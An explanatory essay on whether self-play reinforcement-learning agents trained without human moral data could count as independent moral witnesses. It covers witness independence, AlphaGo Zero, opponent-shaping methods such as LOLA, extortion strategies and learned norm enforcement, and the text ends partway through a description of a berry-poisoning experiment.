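# Could Self-Play Agents Trained Without Human Moral Data Be Independent Moral Reasoners?

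## What an independent moral witness is, and why self-play agents are candidates

Self-play trains an artificial intelligence program by having it interact with copies or earlier versions of itself instead of learning from human examples. It is best known from games such as Go, chess and poker, where it has produced programs that play better than human experts. Researchers also put several learning programs into one simulated world and watch how they treat each other. In some of these worlds, the programs come to share, take turns or punish, without having been given any moral text to imitate. If they arrive at rules like the ones people live by, that agreement might give those rules some support from outside humanity. Whether it does is partly a question about machine learning and partly one in epistemology, the study of what makes a belief justified.

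### Two witnesses and a newspaper

Suppose two people say that a red car caused a crash. One saw it from a balcony, the other from a bus stop, and they have never spoken. Their agreement is good evidence that the car was red. Now suppose that neither saw the crash and both read about it in the same newspaper. They still agree, but the second report adds no evidence to the first, because if the newspaper got the colour wrong, both of them are wrong.

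The philosopher Robert Hudson uses the term "convergence argument" for inferring that what several people report is real because they agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* quotes a classic version from C. I. Lewis, who argued in 1946 that even fairly unreliable witnesses can establish a story if they tell it independently. False witnesses have so many stories to choose from that two would hardly ever pick the same one by chance. Lewis compared such luck to drawing the only white marble from a very large lot several times in a row. The argument depends heavily on the number of possible stories, which is a problem for moral cases because many moral questions have only two answers, and two random guesses would agree half the time.

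The same encyclopedia entry gives independence an exact form. Let A be the claim at issue, E₁ the event that the first witness asserts A, and E₂ the event that the second one does. The witnesses are independent if

$$P(E_2 \mid E_1, A) = P(E_2 \mid A) \quad \text{and} \quad P(E_2 \mid E_1, \neg A) = P(E_2 \mid \neg A).$$

This means that once we know whether the car was red, hearing the first witness doesn't help us predict what the second will say. The newspaper readers fail this test. If the car was blue but the first reader says "red", the newspaper probably printed "red", so the second reader will probably say "red" too.

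Under this definition, independent witnesses' reports can be related, as long as the truth accounts for all of the connection between them. Good witnesses often agree because the same fact influences both of them. *Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) makes this point about jurors. If two jurors are both competent, one's belief that the defendant is guilty makes it more likely that the other believes it too.

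A hidden common cause is an unnoticed factor that makes two sources agree whether or not they are right. The general idea comes from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) works through his example of a touring theatre company. The leading man and the leading lady usually eat at the same restaurant, where the food is tainted one night in ten. Tainted food makes each of them ill with probability 0.8; on other nights the probability is 0.1. So each is ill on 17% of nights. If their illnesses were unrelated, both would be ill on about 2.9% of nights, but the actual figure is 7.3%. Neither actor infects the other, and the difference is due entirely to the shared food. For anyone who knows that the food was tainted, learning that one actor is ill does not change the probability that the other is ill.

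We hope that witnesses agree because what they say is true, but their agreement can also have another common cause. In Dietrich and Spiekermann's example, sunny weather inclines every juror to see the good in the defendant. Even given that the defendant is innocent, one juror's vote to acquit makes a second more likely, because the first is a sign of sunny weather. Secret ballots do not prevent this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns against assuming that votes are independent merely because no voter influences another, and its list of common causes includes shared evidence, a shared language and shared concepts. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) argues that jurors' votes in court always have a common cause of this kind, because the defendant's guilt or innocence affects them only through a shared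 body of evidence. A larger jury may interpret that evidence better, but it cannot make misleading evidence less misleading.

Independence is also not enough. A coin toss is independent of everything people believe about ethics, but it is worthless as a guide to it. Erik Olsson proved the general point that if two reports are independent in the sense above, and neither alone raises the probability of A, then the two together do not raise it either. If each alone does raise it, the two together raise it further than either alone. A useful moral witness therefore has to track moral truth, meaning that it is more likely to deliver a verdict when the verdict is true than when it is false.

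### Why take the human text away

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from an enormous amount of human writing. Developers then adjust them, often using human ratings of their answers, a technique called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Learning Machine Morality* (2023) cites this technique as a prominent example of algorithms that infer moral preferences entirely from human behaviour or text.

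Such a model is in the position of the newspaper reader. Imagine one whose only training text came from a society that defended slavery. It would defend slavery too, and its agreement with that society would be no evidence at all that slavery was permissible. Nothing changes in the logic when the training text contains better opinions. Whatever the truth is, knowing what people wrote helps to predict what the model will output, and this is exactly what the definition of independence rules out. (The model could still be useful in ethics. It might produce an argument that nobody had thought of, which people could then check step by step. But the support would come from the argument, and the fact that the model agrees with its conclusion would add very little.)

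Training an agent without human text seems to make its moral judgments independent, because it removes the most obvious way for human opinion to influence them. Leaving out human data worked in Go, where AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games, but morality has nothing comparable to the rules of Go for determining who was right.

Some philosophers would expect self-play agents to discover objective moral values, if any exist. According to *Against Coercion* (2026), such values would not depend on the details of human or AI nature, so an AI could discover them if it is a rational agent that can track them. It also describes a second possibility, that AI adopts values that evolved in humans. AI and humans would agree in either case, so agreement alone cannot show which has happened. The requirement that the AI can track moral values is also demanding, since an agent that has learned to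 collect points in a simulated orchard is not obviously tracking anything moral.

All this assumes that moral questions have correct answers. In its stronger form, moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) defines it more weakly, as the view that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of them are true. It treats independence from human thought as a further commitment that some accounts add. The idea of a moral witness fits the stronger version best. Dietrich and Spiekermann explicitly exclude views on which people's opinions make an answer correct, because the opinions would then have no separate fact to match.

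### Agents, rewards and equilibria

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a score. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the basic loop. An agent observes something and chooses an action. The environment, which is the simulated world together with its rules, responds with a new observation, and the agent receives a reward. The reward is simply a number. The agent's policy is the rule that maps what it observes to what it does, and training adjusts the policy so as to raise the expected total

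$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. To the learning algorithm, a point for feeding another agent and a point for robbing it are the same point.

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in a shared world, each adjusting its behaviour to raise its own reward. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* that this is harder than learning alone because each agent's surroundings include the other agents, which keep changing. Self-play makes this more manageable by using the agent's own present or past policies to control the other agents.

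If such learning settles, it often settles at an equilibrium, which is a set of strategies where no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
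| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting pays 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. If the other player cooperates with probability $p$, cooperating earns $3p$ on average and defecting earns $5p + (1 - p) = 1 + 4p$. Defecting earns $1 + p$ more, which is positive for every $p$, so an agent that plays the game once per episode and treats its partner's behaviour as a fixed part of the world will drift towards defection. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, and it gives each player 1, while mutual cooperation would give each player 3.

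In a social dilemma, each agent gains by acting selfishly, but all do worse if everyone does. *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes such games as a trade-off between self-interested and mutually beneficial choices. Because of this trade-off, social dilemmas are the usual way to test artificial agents for anything that looks like morality.

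An equilibrium is stable but not necessarily fair. Murphy's other example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other. If both swerve, each gets 6. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. If neither swerves, both get nothing. The game has two lopsided equilibria, in which one driver swerves and the other doesn't, and a third in which both choose at random. The fair outcome of 6 each is not an equilibrium, because either driver could gain by staying on course. So two groups of agents could learn the same game equally well and settle on opposite arrangements, neither of which most people would call just.

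### Behaviour, norms and judgements

Suppose agents trained on a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma end up cooperating. This is only a fact about their behaviour, and many things could explain it. The partner may retaliate against defectors, or the designers may have added a bonus for cooperating. Even an untrained policy that picks at random cooperates half the time.

A norm is a pattern of behaviour that a group follows and enforces by sanctioning those who break it. For example, agents might harvest a shared orchard where a tree stripped bare never grows back. If each agent leaves the last few apples because they are too far away to be worth the walk, the group has no norm against stripping trees. It would have one if the agents also drove off anyone who stripped a tree. A norm takes much more structure than cooperation, since somebody has to give something up to enforce it, but it need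 not be good. A group could just as well punish members who share apples with outsiders.

To hold a moral judgement for reasons, the agent would have to treat stripping the tree as wrong because of whatever makes it wrong, such as the hunger it causes, rather than because of the risk of being driven off. Behaviour is only weak evidence of this. In *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023) start from the idea that morally motivated behaviour should persist as it requires more sacrifice, and measure how far reinforcement learning agents cut back on helping as the sacrifice grows. Agents whose reward included other-regarding preferences cut back less than agents with more self-interested preferences. The test is sensible, but an agent with a fixed habit of helping would also pass it, and the agents that did better in this study had concern for others written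 into their reward.

Some philosophers would reject self-play agents as candidates. *Digital me ontology and ethics* (2020) recounts James Moor's four levels of ethical agent, which run from machines whose actions merely have ethical effects to full ethical agents. Only humans have reached the highest level so far, partly because they have consciousness, free will and intentionality. The paper also describes the view that artificial agents lack the inner mental states that could give their behaviour any moral quality, however human it looks. Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders, by contrast, accept what they call a "mind-less morality".

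This dispute matters less to whether the agents can provide evidence than it seems to, since a thermometer gives good evidence of the temperature without having beliefs about the weather. But people can read a thermometer because someone marked a scale on it, and the agents have no equivalent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent's output is a choice between two actions, and the learning algorithm would work identically if they were named "left" and "right". People, not the agents, infer from "the agents mostly chose the first action" that "the agents favour cooperation", and then that "cooperation is right".

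### The designers are still in the room

The main objection to treating self-play agents as independent witnesses is that people still shape their training, even when it includes no human text. People choose the environment, which determines what the agents can do to one another. They also choose the reward, and Murphy notes that the whole method relies on the user to define it so as to encourage some desired behaviour. Finally, they choose what to measure in the evaluation and what to call it. The people who make these choices hold ordinary human moral beliefs. If their choices carry those beliefs into the result, then the agents have absorbed the designers' morality through rules and scores, and they are not independent witnesses.

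The damage depends on how tightly these choices fix the outcome. Payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 do not dictate cooperation, and in a single round they favor defection. But a designer who sees only defection can let the agents meet repeatedly, give them a memory or let them punish each other, and stop adjusting once cooperation appears. The published result can then match what the designer already believed without anyone cheating or even noticing. Researchers can check for this by varying the design and seeing which verdicts stay the same. A verdict is no evidence for the designers' moral beliefs if it would have come out the same had those beliefs been false, even if the agents never saw any human writing.

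## How self-play teaches an agent without human examples

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory than the other. It has roughly 10<sup>170</sup> legal positions, and a typical position allows about 250 moves, so no computer can work through every continuation. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Rawat (2026) explains in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* that AlphaGo first learned from 30 million positions in human expert games and then improved by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned by self-play without using any human games.

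### The training loop

AlphaGo Zero combines a neural network with a search procedure. The network is a large mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers, its parameters $\theta$. It takes in a board position $s$ and outputs two things:

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

Here $\mathbf{p}$ gives a probability for each move, and $v$ is the predicted result, from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to +1 (a certain win). The parameters start out random, so at first neither output is useful.

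Before each move, the program looks ahead with a tree search, which explores a branching set of possible continuations. It runs 1,600 simulations from the current position. Each one follows a path through positions that the search has already examined, always taking the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + k\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

$Q$ is the average forecast that the search has found after that move, $P$ is the network's probability for the move, $N$ counts how often the search has tried it, and $k$ sets the weight on exploration. The search therefore favours moves with high average forecasts, and moves that the network rates highly but the search has barely tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search adds the forecast to the average for every move along the path. At the end, the search converts its visit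 counts into new move probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. These usually favour stronger moves than $\mathbf{p}$ does, because the search looks ahead and finds replies that $\mathbf{p}$ didn't account for.

The program picks a move using $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, then does the same for the other side with the same network, and continues until the game is over. The rules then determine the result $z$, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Every position from the game becomes a training example, and training adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the loss

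$$\ell(\theta) = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term measures how wrong the forecast was. If the network gave 0.6 to a player who went on to lose, the term is (−1 − 0.6)² = 2.56, while a forecast of −0.8 would give 0.04. The second term is smallest when the network's move probabilities match those of the search. If the search splits 90 to 10 between two moves and the network splits 50 to 50, the term is about 0.69; if the network also splits 90 to 10, it is about 0.33. The last term, weighted by $c$, grows with the size of the parameters and makes the network less likely to memorise its training games.

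The game's result corrects the forecast directly and the move probabilities indirectly, because better forecasts improve the search, which the network learns to copy. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, describe a cycle in which each round makes the program slightly stronger, so the next round's games are better training material.

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself over three days of training, according to Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Learns to Learn Entirely on Its Own* (2017). It then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), the paper in which David Silver's team introduced the program, reports that it had overtaken that version after 36 hours, although the older program had trained for several months. A longer run of 40 days produced a program that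 also beat AlphaGo Master, the strongest earlier version, by 89 games to 11.

### Rediscovering human openings

Over the centuries, Go players have built up a large stock of joseki, the standard sequences of moves in a corner. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that AlphaGo Zero learned joseki from beginner to advanced level during its training. After 10 hours it favoured a weak corner move. After 47 hours it most often played the "3-3 invasion", which is common among human professionals, but it later switched to a new variation.

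AlphaZero, a more general version of the program, learned chess from 44 million games against itself in nine hours. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero discovered all 12 of the openings that people had played more than 100,000 times each in an online database, and that it played each of them frequently during training.

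This is good evidence that the human openings are sound. People's opinions of a joseki could not have influenced AlphaGo Zero's play, because it had no access to them. The rules of Go shaped both human and program play, but that doesn't weaken the evidence, because the rules also determine whether a joseki is good or bad. The program's play also depends on whether a joseki is good. If a sequence were bad for Black, the search would tend to find White's best reply, Black would lose more of the games that contained it, and training would lower the forecast for Black. Coincidence is also unlikely, because with 250 moves to choose from each time, the chance of picking a particular five-move sequence at random is about one in a trillion.

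That last figure overstates the case somewhat, since neither people nor trained programs choose at random, and researchers decided which matches to display. Some chess openings are also very short. The English Opening is a single pawn move, one of only 20 possible first moves for White. Self-play also rewards whatever works against an equally weak opponent, which may be why the program favored a poor corner move after 10 hours. For chess, games against Stockfish, a champion program whose evaluation rules were written by people, provide an outside check. Silver and colleagues had AlphaZero play 100-game matches against it from each of the 12 openings, and AlphaZero won convincingly. AlphaGo Zero's later departure from professional play also strengthens the evidence, because it shows that the program could play differently from professionals, which makes its agreement with them more informative.

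### Human concepts inside the network

AlphaZero may share concepts with human players as well as choices of moves. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, searched the network for concepts that human players use. They treated a concept as a function that assigns a number to a position, for example 1 if the player still has both bishops and 0 otherwise. They wrote 116 of these functions and took others, such as king safety and mobility, from Stockfish's evaluation code. They fed the network positions from a sample of 100,000 games in a chess archive. For each concept, they fitted a simple linear formula, called a probe, that predicts the concept's value from the activity in one layer of the network. Each layer has 16,384 activity values, and the fitting method pushed the probe to use only a few of them. If a probe this simple works on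 positions it was not fitted to, the network must hold the information in a fairly accessible form.

Early in training, the probes explained almost none of the variation in Stockfish's overall score for a position. From 64,000 of the million training steps onwards, they explained more than 75% of it. Many other concepts began to appear at around 32,000 steps, and a second training run gave similar results. The network's early forecasts depended mainly on which side had more pieces, and king safety and mobility became important only later. The probes could not read some concepts at any point in training, many of them about pawns.

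McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that a probe shows only a correlation. The network may represent something that usually accompanies king safety rather than king safety itself. People also chose the concepts to test for, so the probes could find only human ones.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts that people don't have. They searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns behind particular plans of play. They kept a pattern only if another program could learn and use it, and if it carried information present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones. They then turned these patterns into chess puzzles for four top grandmasters. In one position, most players would capture on the side of the board where the fighting is. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to regroup on the other side, which is the only plan that keeps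 its advantage.

All four grandmasters found more of AlphaZero's moves after studying its solutions than before. The sample was small, and because the study compared the grandmasters with their own earlier performance, practice may explain some of the gain. Still, the result suggests that a self-play program can teach experts something new about a subject people have studied for centuries. A grandmaster who doubts the queen retreat can also test it by playing out the position.

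### What DeepMind built in

DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero as starting *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate. The psychologist Gary Marcus disputes this in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), pointing out that DeepMind's programmers supplied the tree search, the board layout and the rules. They also used convolutional layers, which let the network apply a pattern learned in one part of the board to the rest. AlphaGo Zero's training exploited the fact that a Go position stays equivalent when rotated or mirrored. The programmers dropped this feature for chess, where it would have done harm, and that choice required human knowledge. Marcus concludes that the program illustrates "the power of building in the right stuff".

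He is right that AlphaZero did not start from a blank slate. Silver and colleagues list the knowledge they gave it, which includes the rules, the grid structure of the board and the typical number of legal moves. But its independence depends on whether any of this knowledge could lead it to rate a bad opening as good.

Tree search seems unlikely to give an agent human preferences, because it examines sequences of moves in the same way whether or not people like them. Training can also work without it. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained a program called QZero without search or human data. After five months on seven graphics processors, it played at about AlphaGo's level. Convolutional layers are slightly more worrying because they make some patterns easier to learn than others. If people find the same patterns easy, the agent and people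 could overlook the same good moves. But a pattern that loses games still raises the training loss, however easy it was to learn.

AlphaGo Zero would have learned the same joseki (standard corner sequences) even if DeepMind's programmers had been wrong about all of them. The rules of Go do affect what it learns, because they decide which moves win. This doesn't bias the program, since "this is a good opening in Go" is a claim about what happens under those rules. Zhang and colleagues note that MuZero, a later DeepMind program, can learn without predefined rules, but it too needs games with a winner.

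### No rule says who wins at ethics

Suppose that agents in a simulated orchard learn to share apples. The rules of the simulation determine how many apples each agent gets, and the reward determines how many points those apples earn it, but neither determines whether sharing was right. In an interview for MIT Technology Review's *How AlphaZero has rewritten the rules of game play on its own* (2019), Silver said that a reinforcement learning system learns "how to achieve the goals we set it". This is enough for Go, because a good move is one that helps to win, but much of the disagreement in ethics is about which goals to have.

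AlphaGo Zero's play is good evidence about Go because bad corner sequences lose games, and training corrects them. These agents' training has no such correction for moral errors. If sharing apples were wrong, the agents would get exactly the same rewards and would still learn to share. Their behaviour can track moral truth only if moral truth is connected in some way to what earns reward, for instance if morality consists of the rules that benefit everyone who follows them. Some philosophers think it does, but the training run cannot show whether they are right. If the agents came up with a moral idea that was new to people, we could not test it by playing it out, as we can with a new move in Go.

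Go also differs from most social situations in being zero-sum, which means that one player's gain is always the other's loss. In a two-player game of this kind, where both players see the whole board, the value of a position is whatever the best move secures against the best reply:

$$V(s) = \max_{a} \min_{a'} V(T(s,a,a'))$$

where $T(s,a,a')$ is the position after move $a$ and reply $a'$. This value is unique. Two programs that both play perfectly may choose different moves, but they must agree on what a position is worth.

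Games that are not zero-sum usually offer no such guarantee. Chicken had three equilibria, and some games have many more. For example, suppose two agents are dividing ten apples. Each names a number, and each gets what it asked for if the two demands add up to ten or less. Otherwise both get nothing. Five each is an equilibrium, but so is nine for one and one for the other. The agent with one apple can't gain by asking for two, because the total would be eleven and it would get nothing. Every way of dividing all ten apples is an equilibrium, and nothing in the reward makes one of them more correct than the others.

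Self-play can also lead to an outcome in such a game that looks fair. If an agent plays against an exact copy of itself and neither can tell which role it has, a fixed rule makes both demand the same number, so the highest demand that works is five. This training set-up rules out every unequal division from the start, though an observer might report that the agents had discovered equal division. Even when agents share a goal, as in the cooperative card game Hanabi, separate training runs can settle on different conventions.

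### Systems that start from human text

Some systems described with words like "zero" or "evolution" do not meet even the first condition for independence, because they begin with a language model. *Absolute Zero* (2025) trains a model on programming problems that the model invents and solves itself, and checks its work by running the code. The method needs no human-made problems, but it starts with a pretrained language model, which human writing has already shaped. This matters less for programming, because running the code exposes mistakes whatever their source, much as the rules of Go do. If such a model gave a moral verdict, no comparable check would filter out what it had absorbed from people.

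Simulated societies of language models have the same problem. In *An LLM-based Agent Simulation Approach to Study Moral Evolution*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026) placed language-model agents in a prehistoric hunter-gatherer world. The agents could gather plants, hunt, share food, rob, fight and reproduce. Written instructions gave each agent one of four moral types. Universal agents helped everyone, reciprocal agents helped those who helped back, kin-focused agents helped only relatives, and selfish agents helped nobody. Children inherited their parents' type. Across 20 runs in four settings, universal and reciprocal agents survived most stably, while selfish agents did badly.

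The model had already learned from human text what selfish and generous people do, the instructions told it which of them to be, and a separate step had each agent check that it was acting according to its type, so morality did not emerge from nothing here. Zhou and colleagues say that individual behaviour in their simulation comes from following instructions, and that what emerges is which type comes to dominate. They repeated the simulation with several language models, which shows that the result does not depend on the quirks of one, but the models are not independent of each other because they learned from much the same human writing. The study may tell us something about which human moralities would survive under its rules for food, injury and reproduction. To be a candidate for an independent witness, an agent would have to start from random parameters, as AlphaGo Zero did, and learn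 the consequences of sharing and robbing by trying both.

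## How reciprocity and punishment arise among reward-seeking agents

Agents trained from random parameters on reward alone sometimes learn to return favours and punish offenders. Both behaviours resemble parts of human morality, and researchers can trace in some detail how training produces them. Reciprocity needs only two agents that meet repeatedly, while enforcing a norm usually takes a group in which some members punish offences that did not harm them.

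### Why independent learners defect

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents play the game many times, so each can respond to the other's earlier moves. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen et al., 2017) uses a version in which each agent loses 1 point per round when both cooperate and 2 points when both defect. If only one defects, it loses nothing and the cooperator loses 3. The agents remember only the previous round, so each agent's policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible combinations of moves in the previous round.

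Permanent defection is an equilibrium of this game, but so is tit-for-tat on both sides, where each player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other's last move. The game has infinitely many other equilibria.

The simplest approach is for each agent to improve its own policy as if the other's were fixed. Foerster and colleagues call such an agent a naive learner. If $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the two agents' policy parameters and $V_1$ is agent 1's expected total reward, agent 1's update is

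$$\theta_1 \leftarrow \theta_1 + \delta\,\nabla_{\theta_1} V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2)$$

The gradient $\nabla_{\theta_1} V_1$ is the direction in which small changes to $\theta_1$ raise $V_1$ fastest, and $\delta$ sets the step size. The formula treats $\theta_2$ as a constant, even though agent 2 is learning at the same time.

A short calculation shows why this tends to produce defection. Suppose agent 2 cooperates with probability $p$ after agent 1 has cooperated and with probability $q$ after agent 1 has defected. Defecting saves agent 1 exactly one point in the current round, whatever agent 2 does. Cooperating makes agent 2 more likely to cooperate in the next round, by $p - q$, and agent 2's cooperation is worth two points to agent 1. Foerster and colleagues count each round's reward at 0.96 of the previous round's, so cooperation pays only if

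$$0.96 \times 2 \times (p - q) > 1, \quad \text{or} \quad p - q > 0.52$$

Agents with random policies rarely respond that strongly. If $p$ and $q$ are random numbers between 0 and 1, the gap is large enough only about 11% of the time. In the other cases agent 1 learns to defect, and agent 2 does so for the same reason. Once both always defect, neither can gain by changing alone. Over 50 training runs, naive learners lost an average of 1.98 points per round, almost the 2 points they would lose if both always defected.

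Some simple learners can learn to stop defecting. In Q-learning, an agent keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that, under certain conditions, two Q-learners in self-play can move from always defecting to Pavlov, a cooperative strategy that repeats an action after a good result and switches after a bad one. (The word "collude" comes from economics, where people worry that pricing programs will learn to keep prices high.) The proof depends on self-play, but in experiments separate learners also cooperate most of the time.

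### Taking the partner's learning into account

Foerster and colleagues' alternative is Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, or LOLA. A LOLA agent evaluates its policy against the partner it will face after that partner's next learning step. It therefore tries to raise

$$V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2 + \Delta\theta_2), \quad \text{where} \quad \Delta\theta_2 = \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2(\theta_1, \theta_2)$$

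Here $\Delta\theta_2$ is the step that a naive partner would take to raise its own reward $V_2$, and $\eta$ is the size of that step. For small steps, this leads to the update

$$\theta_1 \leftarrow \theta_1 + \delta\,\nabla_{\theta_1} V_1 + \delta\eta\,(\nabla_{\theta_2} V_1)^{\top}\,\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2$$

The middle term is the naive update. In the last term, $\nabla_{\theta_2} V_1$ measures how much agent 1 would gain from each change in agent 2's policy, and $\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2$ measures how agent 1's policy affects the direction of agent 2's learning. Their product pushes agent 1 towards policies that lead agent 2 to learn in ways that benefit agent 1.

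In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agent 1 benefits when agent 2 cooperates, and agent 2 learns to cooperate when agent 1 responds strongly enough to its behaviour. The extra term therefore widens the gap between how agent 1 treats a cooperator and how it treats a defector. Tit-for-tat has the widest gap possible, with $p = 1$ and $q = 0$. The formula includes agent 2's reward only to predict how agent 2 will change, and gives no weight to fairness or to agent 2's welfare.

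Pairs of LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat with a probability of 81% and lost an average of 1.06 points per round. Foerster and colleagues also compared different pairings:

| Pairing | First agent's average reward | Second agent's average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Naive and naive | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA and naive | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA and LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |

A naive learner does better with a LOLA partner than with another naive learner, but it gets less than the LOLA agent does.

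The method also works in a more complex setting, though the results are less clear-cut. In the Coin Game, two agents, one red and one blue, collect red and blue coins on a grid. Each gets a point for any coin it takes, but loses two when the other takes a coin of its colour. Naive learners picked up coins regardless of colour. About 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour. This share fell to about 60% when they had to infer their partner's parameters from its behaviour instead of reading them directly.

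According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the researchers were surprised when LOLA agents rediscovered tit-for-tat, which is some evidence that they hadn't built the strategy in. But they were looking for a learning rule that would lead to reciprocity, and in their paper they warn of "disastrous outcomes" if artificial agents lack it. A rule that produced only defection would not have met their goal, so the choice of LOLA was not neutral between cooperation and defection.

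### Cooperation out of mutual extortion

LOLA's formula predicts that the partner will take a naive learning step, so it is wrong whenever the partner is also a LOLA agent. *COLA* (2022) notes that earlier researchers called this behaviour "arrogant" because each agent acts as if it can shape the other without being shaped in return. For several years, it was unclear why two LOLA agents should end up cooperating.

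In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) trained agents on histories long enough to show a partner learning from one game to the next. Against naive learners, these agents developed extortion, a type of strategy that William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. An extorter makes cooperation profitable for its partner but takes most of the gain.

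One of Press and Dyson's extortion strategies, using the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 from the Prisoner's Dilemma table, cooperates with probability 11/13 after both players cooperated, 1/2 after only the extorter did, 7/26 after only the partner did, and 0 after both defected. Against a partner that always cooperates, the extorter cooperates in 7 out of 11 rounds on average and earns 3.73 per round, while the partner earns 1.91. If the partner always defects, both soon earn 1 per round. The partner therefore does better by cooperating, even though it earns only about half as much as the extorter.

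When two extorters meet, each one's policy makes cooperation more profitable for the other. In Meulemans and colleagues' experiments, both agents then shifted from extortion to mutual cooperation as they learned. This also explains when LOLA works. If its formula covers only a few of the partner's future learning steps, the predicted partner stays close to the real one, which is also an extorter, and the pair cooperates. With many steps, the predicted partner increasingly resembles an ordinary naive learner, so both agents keep extorting and earn little.

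Whether agents learn to cooperate depends on which other agents they train with. Groups that mixed learning-aware agents with naive ones learned to cooperate, while groups of only learning-aware agents kept defecting against each other. Without naive learners in their group, the learning-aware agents never saw one respond to their behaviour, so they had no evidence that rewarding cooperation would change how another agent acted.

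In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found the same dependence with ordinary reinforcement learning. Their agents played half of their games against other learners and half against simple players with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating. Nobody told the agents which type of partner they had, so they learned to work it out during a game of 100 rounds and adapt. Adapting made them open to extortion, and mutual extortion led them to cooperate. When the researchers removed the simple players, or told the agents whom they were facing, the agents defected. The payoffs were the same in every case, so neither result alone shows whether self-interested learners generally discover cooperation.

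Some newer methods build reciprocity in more directly. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes Advantage Alignment, a 2025 method that works with more than two agents. When an agent has recently done better than expected, its training favours actions that help the others, and when it has done worse, its training favours actions that harm them. The formula for this is derived mathematically from the aim of influencing other agents for one's own benefit, but it's close to a written instruction to return good for good and bad for bad.

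Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, went further and had a neural network learn the update rule itself. Once trained, the rule uses only the agent's own experience and payoffs, with no access to its partner's parameters. It had the best average score in a tournament against established methods. But whenever it played against itself in training, Lee and colleagues credited both agents with the average of their two returns. This makes cooperation between copies the goal of that part of training, much as a hand-written social preference would. (They also made the rule independent of what the two actions are called, so a label like "cooperate" could not influence it.)

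Learning-aware agents also treat partners differently depending on whether those partners are learning-aware. Meulemans and colleagues tested theirs in a small world where apples grow faster if somebody spends time cleaning a river. Two learning-aware agents shared the cleaning more fairly than agents trained by other methods. Paired with a naive learner, a learning-aware agent left it most of the cleaning. The naive learner still earned more than it did with partners trained by other methods, but many people would say it was being exploited. If these agents have a morality, it is one in which they treat others fairly when those others can influence them back.

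### Poisonous berries and a pointless taboo

Tit-for-tat is of little use against an offence with no particular victim, so third parties have to enforce the norm. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, PNAS, 2022) studies how agents learn to enforce such norms.

Their agents moved around a two-dimensional world, seeing only the pixels near them, and earned 4 points for each berry they ate. Berries were plentiful, but the pink ones were poisonous. The poison took effect 100 steps after an agent ate one, and from then on each berry earned the agent only 1 point. By then the agent had usually eaten many other berries, so it was hard to learn which one had poisoned it.

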